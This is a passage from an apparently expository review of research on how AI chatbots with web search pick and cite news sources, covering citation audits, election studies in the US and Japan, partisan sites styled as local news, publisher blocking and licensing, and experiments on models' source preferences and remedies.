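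Paywalls made little difference to which claims reached the reader. The models covered distinctive reporting from 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones. Bridgman and Owen think the models could usually cover paywalled reporting because another site had the same information for free. In one spot check, Claude found facts that the *Toronto Star* had reported about a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall, but credited *Toronto Life*, which was free to read. An audit that counted citations would record only *Toronto Life*, even though the reporting was the *Star*'s.

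A fall in the number of outlets cited may not mean that users see fewer claims, at least while those outlets stay in business. It could also hide a dependence on reporters whose employers are never cited. The audit also found that 92% of knowledgeable answers gave no source, but that isn't evidence either way, because it comes from a separate test with web search switched off.

### What users make of the citations

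If users rewarded good sourcing, companies would have a commercial reason to improve it. Yang looked for such a preference in 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Users tended to prefer the longer answer. Their choices had no statistically significant association with the political leaning or quality of the cited outlets, or with the share of citations that went to news.

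Users may still care which sources an answer cites. Most of the questions weren't political, so users often had little reason to care whether an outlet leaned left. The models also rarely cited outlets with low quality ratings, so users had few chances to mark an answer down for citing one. The result might well be different if the question were about abortion and one answer cited the *New York Times* while the other cited Breitbart.

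Yang reports that in an experiment by Li and Aral (2025), adding citations increased people's trust in an answer whether or not the citations were valid or relevant. This is stronger evidence than Yang's own comparisons, which can't show cause and effect as an experiment can. Together, the two studies suggest that the market will do little to correct a model that cites poor sources, or good sources that don't support what it says.

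### What could have caused the pattern

When an audit finds that ChatGPT cites Reuters 23% of the time, there are several possible causes. Reuters may let OpenAI fetch its pages while competitors don't. The search engine may rank Reuters highly for reasons such as speed and relevance. Or the model may see ten suitable pages and pick the one from Reuters because of the name. The citation count would be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, training the model to choose from a wider range of sources wouldn't help if its search tool can't open the other pages.

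It is also now harder to separate the search engine's choice of sources from the model's. A query can contain a "site:" operator, which limits the results to one website. Search Engine Land reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking uses this operator to restrict searches to trusted domains and often sends more than ten queries for one answer. A model that searches only Reuters for a story has already chosen its source, even if it then cites every page returned. Comparing cited pages with retrieved pages would miss this choice, so an auditor also needs the queries.

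Zhang and colleagues found that when an AI product and a search engine returned the same website for a query, it was most often the search engine's top result. This suggests that search ranking influences which websites AI products return. But most websites in their data didn't appear in both, and the AI products may have run different queries from the one the researchers typed. The same pattern would also appear if the models and the search engines independently selected the same good pages.

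A researcher could separate the causes by giving several models identical search results to see whether they cite different pages, then giving one model results from several search engines. Some developers' tools allow such experiments, but the large audits of finished products didn't include them. Yang says that an observational study of this kind can't identify the cause.

Audits also go out of date quickly because the products keep changing. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, November 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings held steady. If ordinary rankings had driven ChatGPT's citations, the citations should have held steady too, so something probably changed on OpenAI's side. OpenAI hadn't announced a change, and anyone relying on an audit from October would not have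 known about it.

Searchable saw another abrupt change across more than 5,000 brands it tracks. The number of pages that ChatGPT showed as consulted rose overnight from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, and most of the increase went to regulators' websites. The company can't tell whether ChatGPT had begun to do more research or only to disclose more of it. Search Engine Journal adds that ChatGPT has been retrieving more pages but citing fewer websites per answer. Audits of retrieved pages and of cited pages could therefore show opposite trends in the same month.

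Even a complete record of queries, results and citations wouldn't show whether the cited pages shaped the answer. The Canadian audit comes closest to showing this, because its articles were newer than the models' training data. When a model reproduced a detail from one of them, the detail almost certainly came from the web. But it could have come from the original article, a rewrite or an agency report, and the page the model cited may not be the one it used. On older disputes, such as the effects of the minimum wage, the model may have been able to give most of its answer without searching.

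## Election studies that trace searches, sources and advice

In 2026, researchers studying elections recorded what AI models searched for as well as what they cited. One study also recorded which party the models told people to vote for. Elections suit this research because researchers can ask a model the same question about dozens of races. The answers also mix facts that anyone can check, such as a registration deadline, with choices that depend on a voter's values.

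### Thirty-five Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five leading models the same question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race each day. The question was open-ended, so each model had to decide whether a voter needed voting instructions, the candidates' positions or the latest polls.

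The models differed in what they searched for first. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini almost never searched for polls and searched mainly for the candidates' positions. Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote.

The citations differed in much the same way. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's went to news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a government or campaign site. In the American audit by Minici and colleagues a year earlier, Claude had favoured official sites more than the other models did.

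Each mix of sources leaves something out. A state election office is the best source on how to register, but it won't evaluate a candidate's housing plan. A campaign site is a good source on what the candidate promises but a bad one on whether the candidate's record supports those promises. Some models cited Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes, more often than any site that averages polls. Betting prices may forecast the winner fairly well, but they don't help a voter choose between the candidates.

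The most-used news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo (which republishes stories from many outlets) for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs shared less than 10% of their sources.

An overlap below 10% between models is probably too low to be mostly the result of random variation between runs. When Schulte and colleagues repeated a prompt on the same AI product, the sources overlapped by 32 to 43% on average, though their study used different questions. The models' different search queries probably account for part of the gap.

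Low overlap between models doesn't mean that any one of them offers a wide selection. Suppose four models each give 40% of their news citations to a favourite outlet and 1% to each of 60 others, and no outlet appears on more than one model's list. Each model then has an HHI of 1,660, equivalent to about 6 equally cited outlets. Pooling the four gives an HHI of 415, equivalent to about 24. A researcher who pooled the citations would report fairly diverse sourcing, but a voter who only ever asks one of the models would see the narrower selection. (The shares here are invented. A model can have a favourite outlet without relying on it heavily.)

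### Voting advice in Japan

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, traced the process from web search to voting recommendation. In the last week before Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026, they sent 36,300 synthetic voter profiles to five inexpensive models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web. Each profile gave a sex, a region and an urban or rural home, and 96% also stated a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues. They instructed the models, in Japanese, to search the web and name one of eleven parties.

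When the profile contained no opinion, the models rarely recommended the Japanese Communist Party (JCP), choosing it 0% to 7.3% of the time. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok chose the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41% to 50% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini declined to choose a party more than half the time.

Stating a left-leaning opinion changed this greatly. The table shows the change in the JCP's share, in percentage points, compared with profiles that stated no opinion.

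| Stated opinion | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast (web only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Build cooperative relations with China | +60 | +42 | 0 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | +48 | +44 | +28 |
| Remove the consumption tax on food | −7 | +6 | −2 |

Over all twelve issues, a left-leaning opinion raised the JCP's share by an average of 29 to 60 points in the four models that searched only the web. The voter's sex, region and type of area made little difference by comparison.

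All five models moved towards the JCP, but not on every issue. When the voter wanted a lower consumption tax, there was almost no effect, perhaps because six parties, some of them right-wing, wanted to cut the tax permanently or abolish it. When the voter wanted more foreign workers to relieve labour shortages, GPT-5 Mini moved 72 points towards the LDP instead.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the models' lean towards the JCP to which sites the models can read. The party keeps its whole website open, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (Red Flag), while Japan's big newspapers restrict AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The party's site was among the five most-cited sites for four of the five models. Gemini was the exception, because it included a link in only 0.1% of its answers. In 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, party sites (mainly the JCP's) were the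 most-cited type of source.

They also tested whether four models could tell a party's publicity from journalism by having them label 30 web addresses as news media or public relations. The list contained 13 newspapers and broadcasters, the news pages of all 11 parties and 6 decoys, such as a car company's online magazine. Each model labelled the list 100 times with search on and 100 times with it off. The models labelled the newspapers and broadcasters correctly almost every time. Their labels for party pages varied a lot, and in some conditions a model called a party page news nearly every time. Turning search on didn't reliably improve the labels.

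*Akahata* is harder to classify than the other party pages because it has a masthead, news stories and signed editorials. Miyazaki and Hall accept that calling it news media isn't simply a mistake. The models had only two labels, and neither meant "newspaper owned by a party", so a model could have picked "news" even if it could correctly identify the publisher. The labelling test doesn't measure whether a model names the owner when it cites *Akahata*, which would be more useful for a voter to know.

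### Did the open website cause the recommendations?

*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary of the study from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), attributes the results to which sources the models can access. The study's supplementary tests make this doubtful, at least for sources a model finds by searching.

In March 2026, after the election, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with and without web search. If the models favoured the JCP because they had just read its website, the preference should have mostly disappeared without search. It weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In three larger models, a left-leaning opinion raised the JCP's share almost as much without search as with it, or more: by 60 points without search and 56 with it in GPT-5.4, 40 and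 46 in Grok 4.20, and 42 and 43 in Claude Opus 4.6. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 96 of 100 times without search. Miyazaki and Hall conclude in the supplement that the link between left-leaning opinions and the JCP seems to be a structural feature of the models and not a response to web search. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the causal claim in the abstract.

The tests of larger models used only 100 profiles per model in each condition. That is enough to show that a preference of 40 points or more remains without search. Only four of the 100 profiles stated no opinion, which is too few to show how a model treats such voters.

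The citations don't fit the explanation well either. Grok used newspapers most, and they were the most-cited type of source in 48% of the web-only version's answers. GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party sites. If party pages were pulling the models towards the JCP, GPT-5 Mini should have shown the stronger effect, but on most issues Grok did. Miyazaki and Hall say that the citation patterns describe each model's sources but don't explain why the models' recommendations differed.

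The recommendation could also have led to the citations. A model that has already chosen the JCP may link to the party's website for that reason, just as it would link to the LDP's if it had chosen the LDP. Comparing the sites a model cited before and after it was given the voter's opinion would help to separate the two explanations, but each answer came from a single prompt that already contained the opinion.

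The X comparison gives some support to the idea that sources affect the advice. Adding X to Grok's searches made X its most-cited site. No party's overall share moved by more than about two points, but results on individual issues changed more. For example, the effect of opposing nuclear power on the JCP's share fell from about 90 points to 67.

If live search isn't the main cause, the simplest of several other possible explanations is that the JCP is a good match. It holds the left-leaning position on most of the issues, so recommending it is often defensible. But on each of those issues at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, holds the same position. A good match can therefore explain why the JCP is a plausible recommendation, but not why the models so often choose it over those parties. On China, the JCP told the *Yomiuri* newspaper that it neither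 favoured nor opposed stronger relations, while the Social Democrats were in favour, yet GPT-5 Mini and Gemini still moved towards the JCP.

The design of the prompt may explain some of that. A model that rates three parties as equally suitable but must name one could name the same one every time, making a slight preference look overwhelming. The prompt also listed the parties in a fixed order, with the JCP fifth, Reiwa sixth and the Social Democrats ninth. If models tend to break ties in favour of the earlier name, they would pick the JCP in any tie with the other two. Shuffling the list would have been an easy way to test this.

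Training data is another possible explanation, and probably the best one for the results without search. The JCP has existed since 1922 and Reiwa only since 2019, so the training data presumably contains far more text linking the JCP to pacifism and opposition to corporate money. *Akahata*'s open archive may have supplied some of it. In that case Miyazaki and Hall would be partly right about the cause, because the party's openness would have influenced the models during training. But newspapers could not undo that influence just by letting search crawlers in now.

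A direct test would be to run the same profiles with the JCP's site excluded from the search results, and again with the Social Democrats' site excluded. Until someone does this, the study is strong evidence that models from several companies recommend one party to many left-leaning Japanese voter profiles, but only weak evidence that the party's website causes those recommendations. It also doesn't show that any real voter followed the advice.

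### Partisan sites styled as local news

In the American midterms, some of the pages that looked like journalism came from partisan websites that imitate local news outlets, which critics call "pink slime." According to Columbia Journalism Review, the label refers to the sites' heavy use of cheap, automated stories, and one network, Metric Media, has more than 1,200 sites.

NewsGuard's analysts tested how often chatbots cite pink slime sites and published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main figures. The analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots questions based on the sites' recent coverage. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one pink slime site. In 7.7%, such a site was the only source cited in the text, although others were listed at the end.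 Only one answer described the source as partisan.

The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. Each chatbot was asked 24 questions, so these rates represent 17 answers and 7 answers, which is a real difference. Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7% are only two answers apart. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this gap may be due more to the left-leaning sites publishing far more often than to any bias in the chatbots.

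The 48.2% comes from questions about candidates and issues that the twelve partisan sites had covered, perhaps including races that few other outlets cover, so it doesn't mean that half of all election answers rely on such sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the company sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. An independent repeat of the audit would therefore be useful, but readers can check the central finding, the missing disclosure, without accepting NewsGuard's ratings.

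Huo (2026) reports for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT, when asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive House race, and NPR couldn't find out who ran them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 ChatGPT answers, about half of those tested, cited the network.

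Huo adds that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. The pages were on the open web, so a company can apparently keep them out of its answers, through either its search ranking or its model. But Gemini cited pink slime sites in ten of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit, so whatever protected Google's products from one network didn't work against the others.

A reader who opens the *Beacon*'s home page can see the problem, because it has 16 stories about one man. A model that reads only the page from its search results gets a single article that looks like local reporting. To find out what kind of site it is, the model would need to make a second request, for the home page or for information about the publisher. *Akahata* exposed the same weakness, although it is at least open about who owns it.

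Chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard also put those questions to the largest search engines. The pink slime audit needs the same comparison with search engines.

### Blocks, paywalls and licences

A model can only choose among pages that its search tool can find and fetch. Publishers restrict this access in several ways. The mildest is robots.txt, a file in which a publisher asks named crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site's pages. Compliance is voluntary. A publisher can also block crawlers it recognizes, so the model gets an error or a bot check instead of the article. A paywall usually leaves the headline and perhaps the opening paragraphs visible, so the model may find and cite the article without reading most of it.

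These restrictions are more common on some kinds of sites than others. News publishers have a reason to restrict access because they sell what they write, while campaigns, parties and pink slime sites want as many readers as possible. VOA reported during the 2024 campaign that two-thirds of the news sites NewsGuard considered high-quality blocked generative AI models from using their coverage. That figure is now two years old. It also doesn't measure the share of good journalism missing from AI search, because a publisher may block the crawlers that collect training data but admit those that serve search.

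In 2025, Japan's newspaper publishers' association called on AI companies to obey robots.txt, and said that major newspapers already had such barriers in place. Yet the newspaper *Nikkei* was the most-cited site for the web-only version of Grok during the election, while GPT-5 Mini used newspapers as its main type of source in only 12.9% of answers. The companies' products may differ in whether they obey robots.txt, or in what they can get from a search index without visiting the site. The BBC's attempts to keep AI companies out had similarly uneven results in Britain. *Nikkei* and another newspaper, the *Asahi Shimbun*, have sued Perplexity in Tokyo, according to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall's article about the Japanese study.

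For *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), the *Washington Post* asked chatbots from six companies to write a voters' guide for an address in each of about 3,100 American counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a one-man site built by AI agents, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site said that a senator had supported a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one. Meanwhile, Ballotpedia, an established election reference with a staff of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings.

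Ballotpedia lifted the block in October, the same week that the *Post* showed its results to OpenAI, which says it acts on such reports. ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief then fell to 4% in a second round of tests. Either event could explain the drop, so it's unclear whether the block had led ChatGPT to use the Ballot Brief. Claude faced no such block and first used voter guides from established non-profits, but in the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief. Anthropic didn't explain the change, which suggests that access isn't the only thing that determines whether a model uses a better source.

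There is little evidence so far that licences solve the access problem, though they may well help. OpenAI and Anthropic had advertised partnerships for reliable election information before the midterms. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found that these did not prevent significant errors, including a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) says there was no published evidence by May that licensing improves citations. It notes that ChatGPT's search failed completely 57% of the time in a test that included articles from licensed publishers. This shows that a licence doesn't guarantee a successful search, but determining whether licences help would require separate failure rates for licensed and unlicensed publishers.

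In the Free Systems article, Hall argues that blanket blocking leaves models to rely on partisan sources, and favours negotiated access instead. (Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta, which makes AI models and would be a buyer of licences for that access.) The argument is sound about which pages are available, because a model can't cite an independent report that it can't find. Hall also proposes that election commissions or non-partisan groups publish every party's positions in a common machine-readable format. For a question like the Japanese one, this might help more than giving models access to newspapers, since the Social Democrats' position would then be as easy to find as the JCP's. It would not reduce the part of the JCP's advantage that remains when search is off, unless the model gave the new data more weight than what it had learned in training.

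## Experiments on source labels: whom models believe

Experiments can show whether a model cites a page for its contents or for the name at the top, which audits can't. They keep the text the same and change only the name, so if the model then chooses differently, the name caused the change. A model has a source preference if it favours information because of who it is attributed to when the content is equal.

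The order of the options can also distort the results. Many models favour the first or the second option whatever it contains, so researchers run each comparison in both orders and average the results. A model that always picked the first option would then show no source preference.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran this test on 13 open-weight models. They invented the people, buildings and events in it so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. In one example, two tables about a woman named Sarah Kim agree on her profession, height and eye colour, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model has to say which date is right. The full test has 7,440 such pairs.

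The model first sees each pair without any sources. It then sees the pair again with a source named on each table, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights on one and the social media user @GrantedMortal7505 on the other. The sources are invented too, which keeps the politics and reputation of real newspapers out of the results. The score for each pair is

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources)

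where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Schuster and colleagues average this over all the pairs. If a model gave the 1986 date 50% without sources and 65% once the registry backed it and the user backed the other date, the preference for the registry would be 15 points.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, 11 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private persons and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, which is close to the order in which reporters turn to elite sources. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

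The models had no good way to settle most of these conflicts, but when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability, and three of the 13 gave it 1% or less. The same ranking of sources appeared in 11 models.

The newspapers were invented, so none had a record of accuracy. Models still favored a claim from a source with a name like the *Hearthview District Daily Sun* over one from a named person. This is worrying because many partisan websites have names like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, although this experiment didn't include such sites.

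### Copies count for more than sources

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether weak sources could beat a strong one by outnumbering it. In each conflict, they set a government agency against social media users, and varied both the number of users and the number of times the users' table appeared. The figures below are the average shifts in the score, in points, compared with one user and one copy.

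| | One copy of the table | Two copies of the table |
|---|---|---|
| One social media user | starting point | 30.0 |
| Two social media users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over the government source, even if both copies named the same user. The models still favored the government source when a single copy of the table named two users.

A second copy of the text from the same user moved the score by roughly 28 to 30 points, while adding a second user moved it by only about 4 to 6. (These differences are approximate because the averages ignore the direction of each model's shift.) A model that was weighing support would give some weight to the second user, who might have separate knowledge of Sarah Kim's date of birth, and none to the second copy, which adds no information. Most of what looks like deference to a majority is therefore a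 response to seeing the same text twice.

People make a similar mistake, rating a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The models' mistake matters for search because pages that seem to confirm a claim independently often share a source. If five newspapers print the same agency report and one local reporter contradicts it, a model could favor the agency's version because it is repeated, as happened with the repeated table.

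The size of the effect in today's search agents is uncertain. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without first reasoning about the conflict. A current model that reasons before it answers might notice that two pages are copies. The copies were also identical tables, whereas websites often rewrite what they take from each other.

### Left, right and centre

Models have learned the reputations of real news outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, the model acted as an experienced news editor, read one article of each kind and picked the one that best met journalistic standards.

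The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version of the test and showed them in another. In three more versions, they swapped the names between articles, so that a left-leaning outlet's article might carry a right-leaning outlet's name, or the reverse. They also shuffled the order of the articles.

Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names also changed their choices. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they would choose a right-leaning outlet's article if it was labelled with the name of a favoured outlet. The smaller models generally had weaker preferences. Even without the names, the models' choices were skewed against the right-leaning articles, so the text also affected them. Showing the names increased that skew.

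Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at citations, which are closer to what a search product shows its users. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with a short passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet about the same event, and asked for an answer with citations. Their index of bias is

(L − R) / (L + R) × 100

where L and R are the numbers of citations to the left- and right-leaning passages. The index was above zero for every model, ranging from 5.0 to 10.6. Even the highest value means only about 55 citations to the left for every 45 to the right.

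Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the bias, and swapping them moved the index about twice as far in the same direction, so the citations followed the names. The models were unlikely to be reacting to the politics of the text, because they struggled to detect it. GPT-4o correctly identified a passage's leaning 64% of the time from the text alone, compared with 50% by guessing, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone.

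A split of 55 to 45 is far too small to explain the 20 to 1 and 48 to 1 ratios Yang found in deployed products. The studies used different models and classified outlets differently, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, if the preference in deployed products is close to this size, most of the imbalance must come from something else, such as which pages the search returns.

### Asking a model whom it trusts

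A model's answers about which sources it trusts are a poor guide to what it does, though asking would take far less work than running thousands of comparisons. Khan and colleagues asked models to rank pairs of sources directly, then had them choose between items with equivalent content from the same sources. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and types of source.

Models usually stated stronger preferences than they showed in their choices. When Ministral-8B was asked directly to compare shopping websites, the share of comparisons each site won varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. When it had to choose between identical products from those websites, the standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points. The direct questions alone would have greatly overstated how much the website affected the model's choices.

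Sometimes a model's stated preference is even the opposite of the one it acts on. Schuster and colleagues made 195 comparisons between a model's preference when asked and its preference when resolving a conflict. In 139 of them, the stated preference had the same direction and was significantly stronger, but in 38 the model went from significantly preferring one source to significantly preferring the other. An auditor therefore has to observe a model's choices, preferably in a task close to the one it will do for users.

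### Live search for products, hotels and papers

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the documents. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) instead let 12 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web. The study used 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. It did not test disputed questions, where opposing sides have rival evidence.

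The agent in this study saw each result's title, web address and an excerpt, but couldn't open the page. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the result's source. The researchers then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated the list so every result appeared once in each position.

The preference score measures how much more often, in percentage points, an agent picks a website's results than an average website's, with requirements and position held equal. In searches for papers, the score for arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, ranged from +16 to +34 across the 12 models. In searches for hotels, Facebook's score ranged from −19 to −52. Preferences sometimes differed between similar websites, as when all 12 models preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target.

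The most striking result concerns pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. Counting only the cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two, it picked the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred website and the better one from a dispreferred website. When the websites were the other way round, it picked the worse item 2% of the time. With two neutral websites the figure was 19%. (All three are medians over models and types of request.)

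Some of this gap follows from the method, because a website counted as preferred if agents had picked its results more often in the same searches. It is more striking that the preference outweighed a missing requirement, though some of those choices may have been sensible. Among the 20 most common sources in shopping searches, the six that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. A video review of a pair of boots can meet every listed requirement without giving the user a way to buy them.

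To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues took pairs of equally suitable items, masked the websites' names in the text and swapped the addresses. In shopping, an item was picked 19 to 65 percentage points more often with a preferred address than with a disfavoured one. The gap was 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels, where it was statistically significant for only some models. The address alone therefore affects the choice, but an agent that sees a Facebook address may reasonably infer that the page is a post and not a shop, so the shopping figures probably overstate unfounded favouritism.

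The study is useful for disputed questions mainly because it finds source preferences in current models and in results from live search. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so the problem isn't obviously fading. But the 68% figure doesn't carry over to a question about the minimum wage, because nobody has a checklist for judging which of two economists' papers meets one fewer requirement.

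### Instructions that fail and information that helps

Prompting models to avoid source bias mostly failed in two studies. Khan and colleagues told the model to focus on the quality of the article and "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". This did little, and in some cases it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues tested one prompt that asked for unbiased citations and another that asked the model to analyse each document's political bias first. Both mostly made the left-leaning bias worse.

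Song and colleagues had more success, but not with every prompt. They had noticed that when an excerpt left out the price, agents justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it was usually cheap. They tried three remedies on pairs of equally suitable products. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the preferred shop without a remedy and with each one.

| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both | Told that the address has no relation to price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
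|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Telling the model that the address has no relation to the price, the instruction most like Khan's, failed here too. The remedies that worked gave the model specific information to use in place of its assumption. A model told to disregard a shop's reputation still has to choose without having the price. The price, or information that the other shop is usually cheap, gives it a reason to choose differently. This is the most likely explanation for the contrast, although the two studies also differed in models and tasks.

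Another of Khan and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When they asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers and told it to focus on price, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Models can follow an instruction to look for something but are much worse at following one to leave something out.

Neither successful remedy fully solves the problem. Telling the model that the other shop is cheap adds an opposite bias. It works only if the developer knows which shop the model disfavours, and it would presumably work just as well if the statement were false. On a disputed question, this would be like telling the model that a particular newspaper is usually right. Adding the missing facts is more honest, and on a disputed question these might be how a study was done or whether the reporter saw the event. But in Qwen3.5 27B, adding the price lowered the preferred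 shop's share only from 96% to 94%, so most of that model's preference had some other cause.

To counter the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues told models to identify the sources behind each answer, judge their credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking of sources. They then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given when each table appeared once.

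The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between government and social media, even though the training examples had used only newspapers and private persons. The preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. This result is promising, but it comes from one small model and invented tables. Training a model to discount copies also doesn't teach it to give extra weight to two independent sources.

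Training can create source preferences as well as reduce them. Song and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with made-up shops. The better product was always the right choice, but in one version it carried a particular shop's name 80% of the time. After this training, the models chose that shop in 70 to 75% of pairs where the products were equally good. When the better product had carried the shop's name only 20% of the time, they chose the shop in 25 to 29% of equal pairs, and with an even split they had no preference. Training with an even split also reduced an existing preference for Amazon, from 54 to 63% of comparisons with three other shops to 50 to 52%.

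Developers could apply the same idea to news by balancing how often each outlet supplies the better answer in the training data. But if one outlet really is more accurate, an even split would teach the model to ignore that. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) also reports a method that reduces the influence of outlets' names in news tasks.

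### Evidence or prejudice

A source preference isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who sees two dates of birth for Sarah Kim, one from a civil registry and one from an anonymous user, should probably believe the registry. Suppose that registries are right about such things 90% of the time and anonymous users 70% of the time. If the two dates were equally likely beforehand, exactly one is right, and the sources make their mistakes independently, the probability that the registry is right is

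0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

A preference of 29 points for the registry would then be exactly right. If a second user who was also right 70% of the time independently backed the other date, the probability that the registry is right would fall to 0.62. If the first user posted the same date again, it would stay at 0.79. Without real accuracy rates, we can't tell whether the models' preference for government sources is too strong or too weak. But no accuracy rates could justify a 30-point shift caused by repeating one user's table.

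A model's preference for a source is reasonable if the source's name predicts accuracy on the kind of claim at issue. Some preferences meet this standard. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision, which is a sensible pattern for a medical journal. Other preferences changed with the wording of the label. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether they saw its founding year or the number of years since. These changes in wording don't affect a source's reliability, so the models must be reacting partly to the words themselves.

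Two more studies suggest that models' trust often doesn't track reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models received a wrong hint on a multiple-choice question from a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The study's measure of how often the hint misled a model rose from 1% at the lowest stated reliability to 59% at the highest for Gemma, and from 3% to 20% for Claude. Following a source that is right 90% of the time is often reasonable, even if it is wrong in this case. Qwen's rate stayed between 26% and 28%, which is hard to defend either for a source that is usually wrong or for one that is usually right. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no statistically significant link between a source's reliability and its influence in a follow-up test of two models. Telling the models that they had retrieved the claim, or that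 it had been verified, didn't help.

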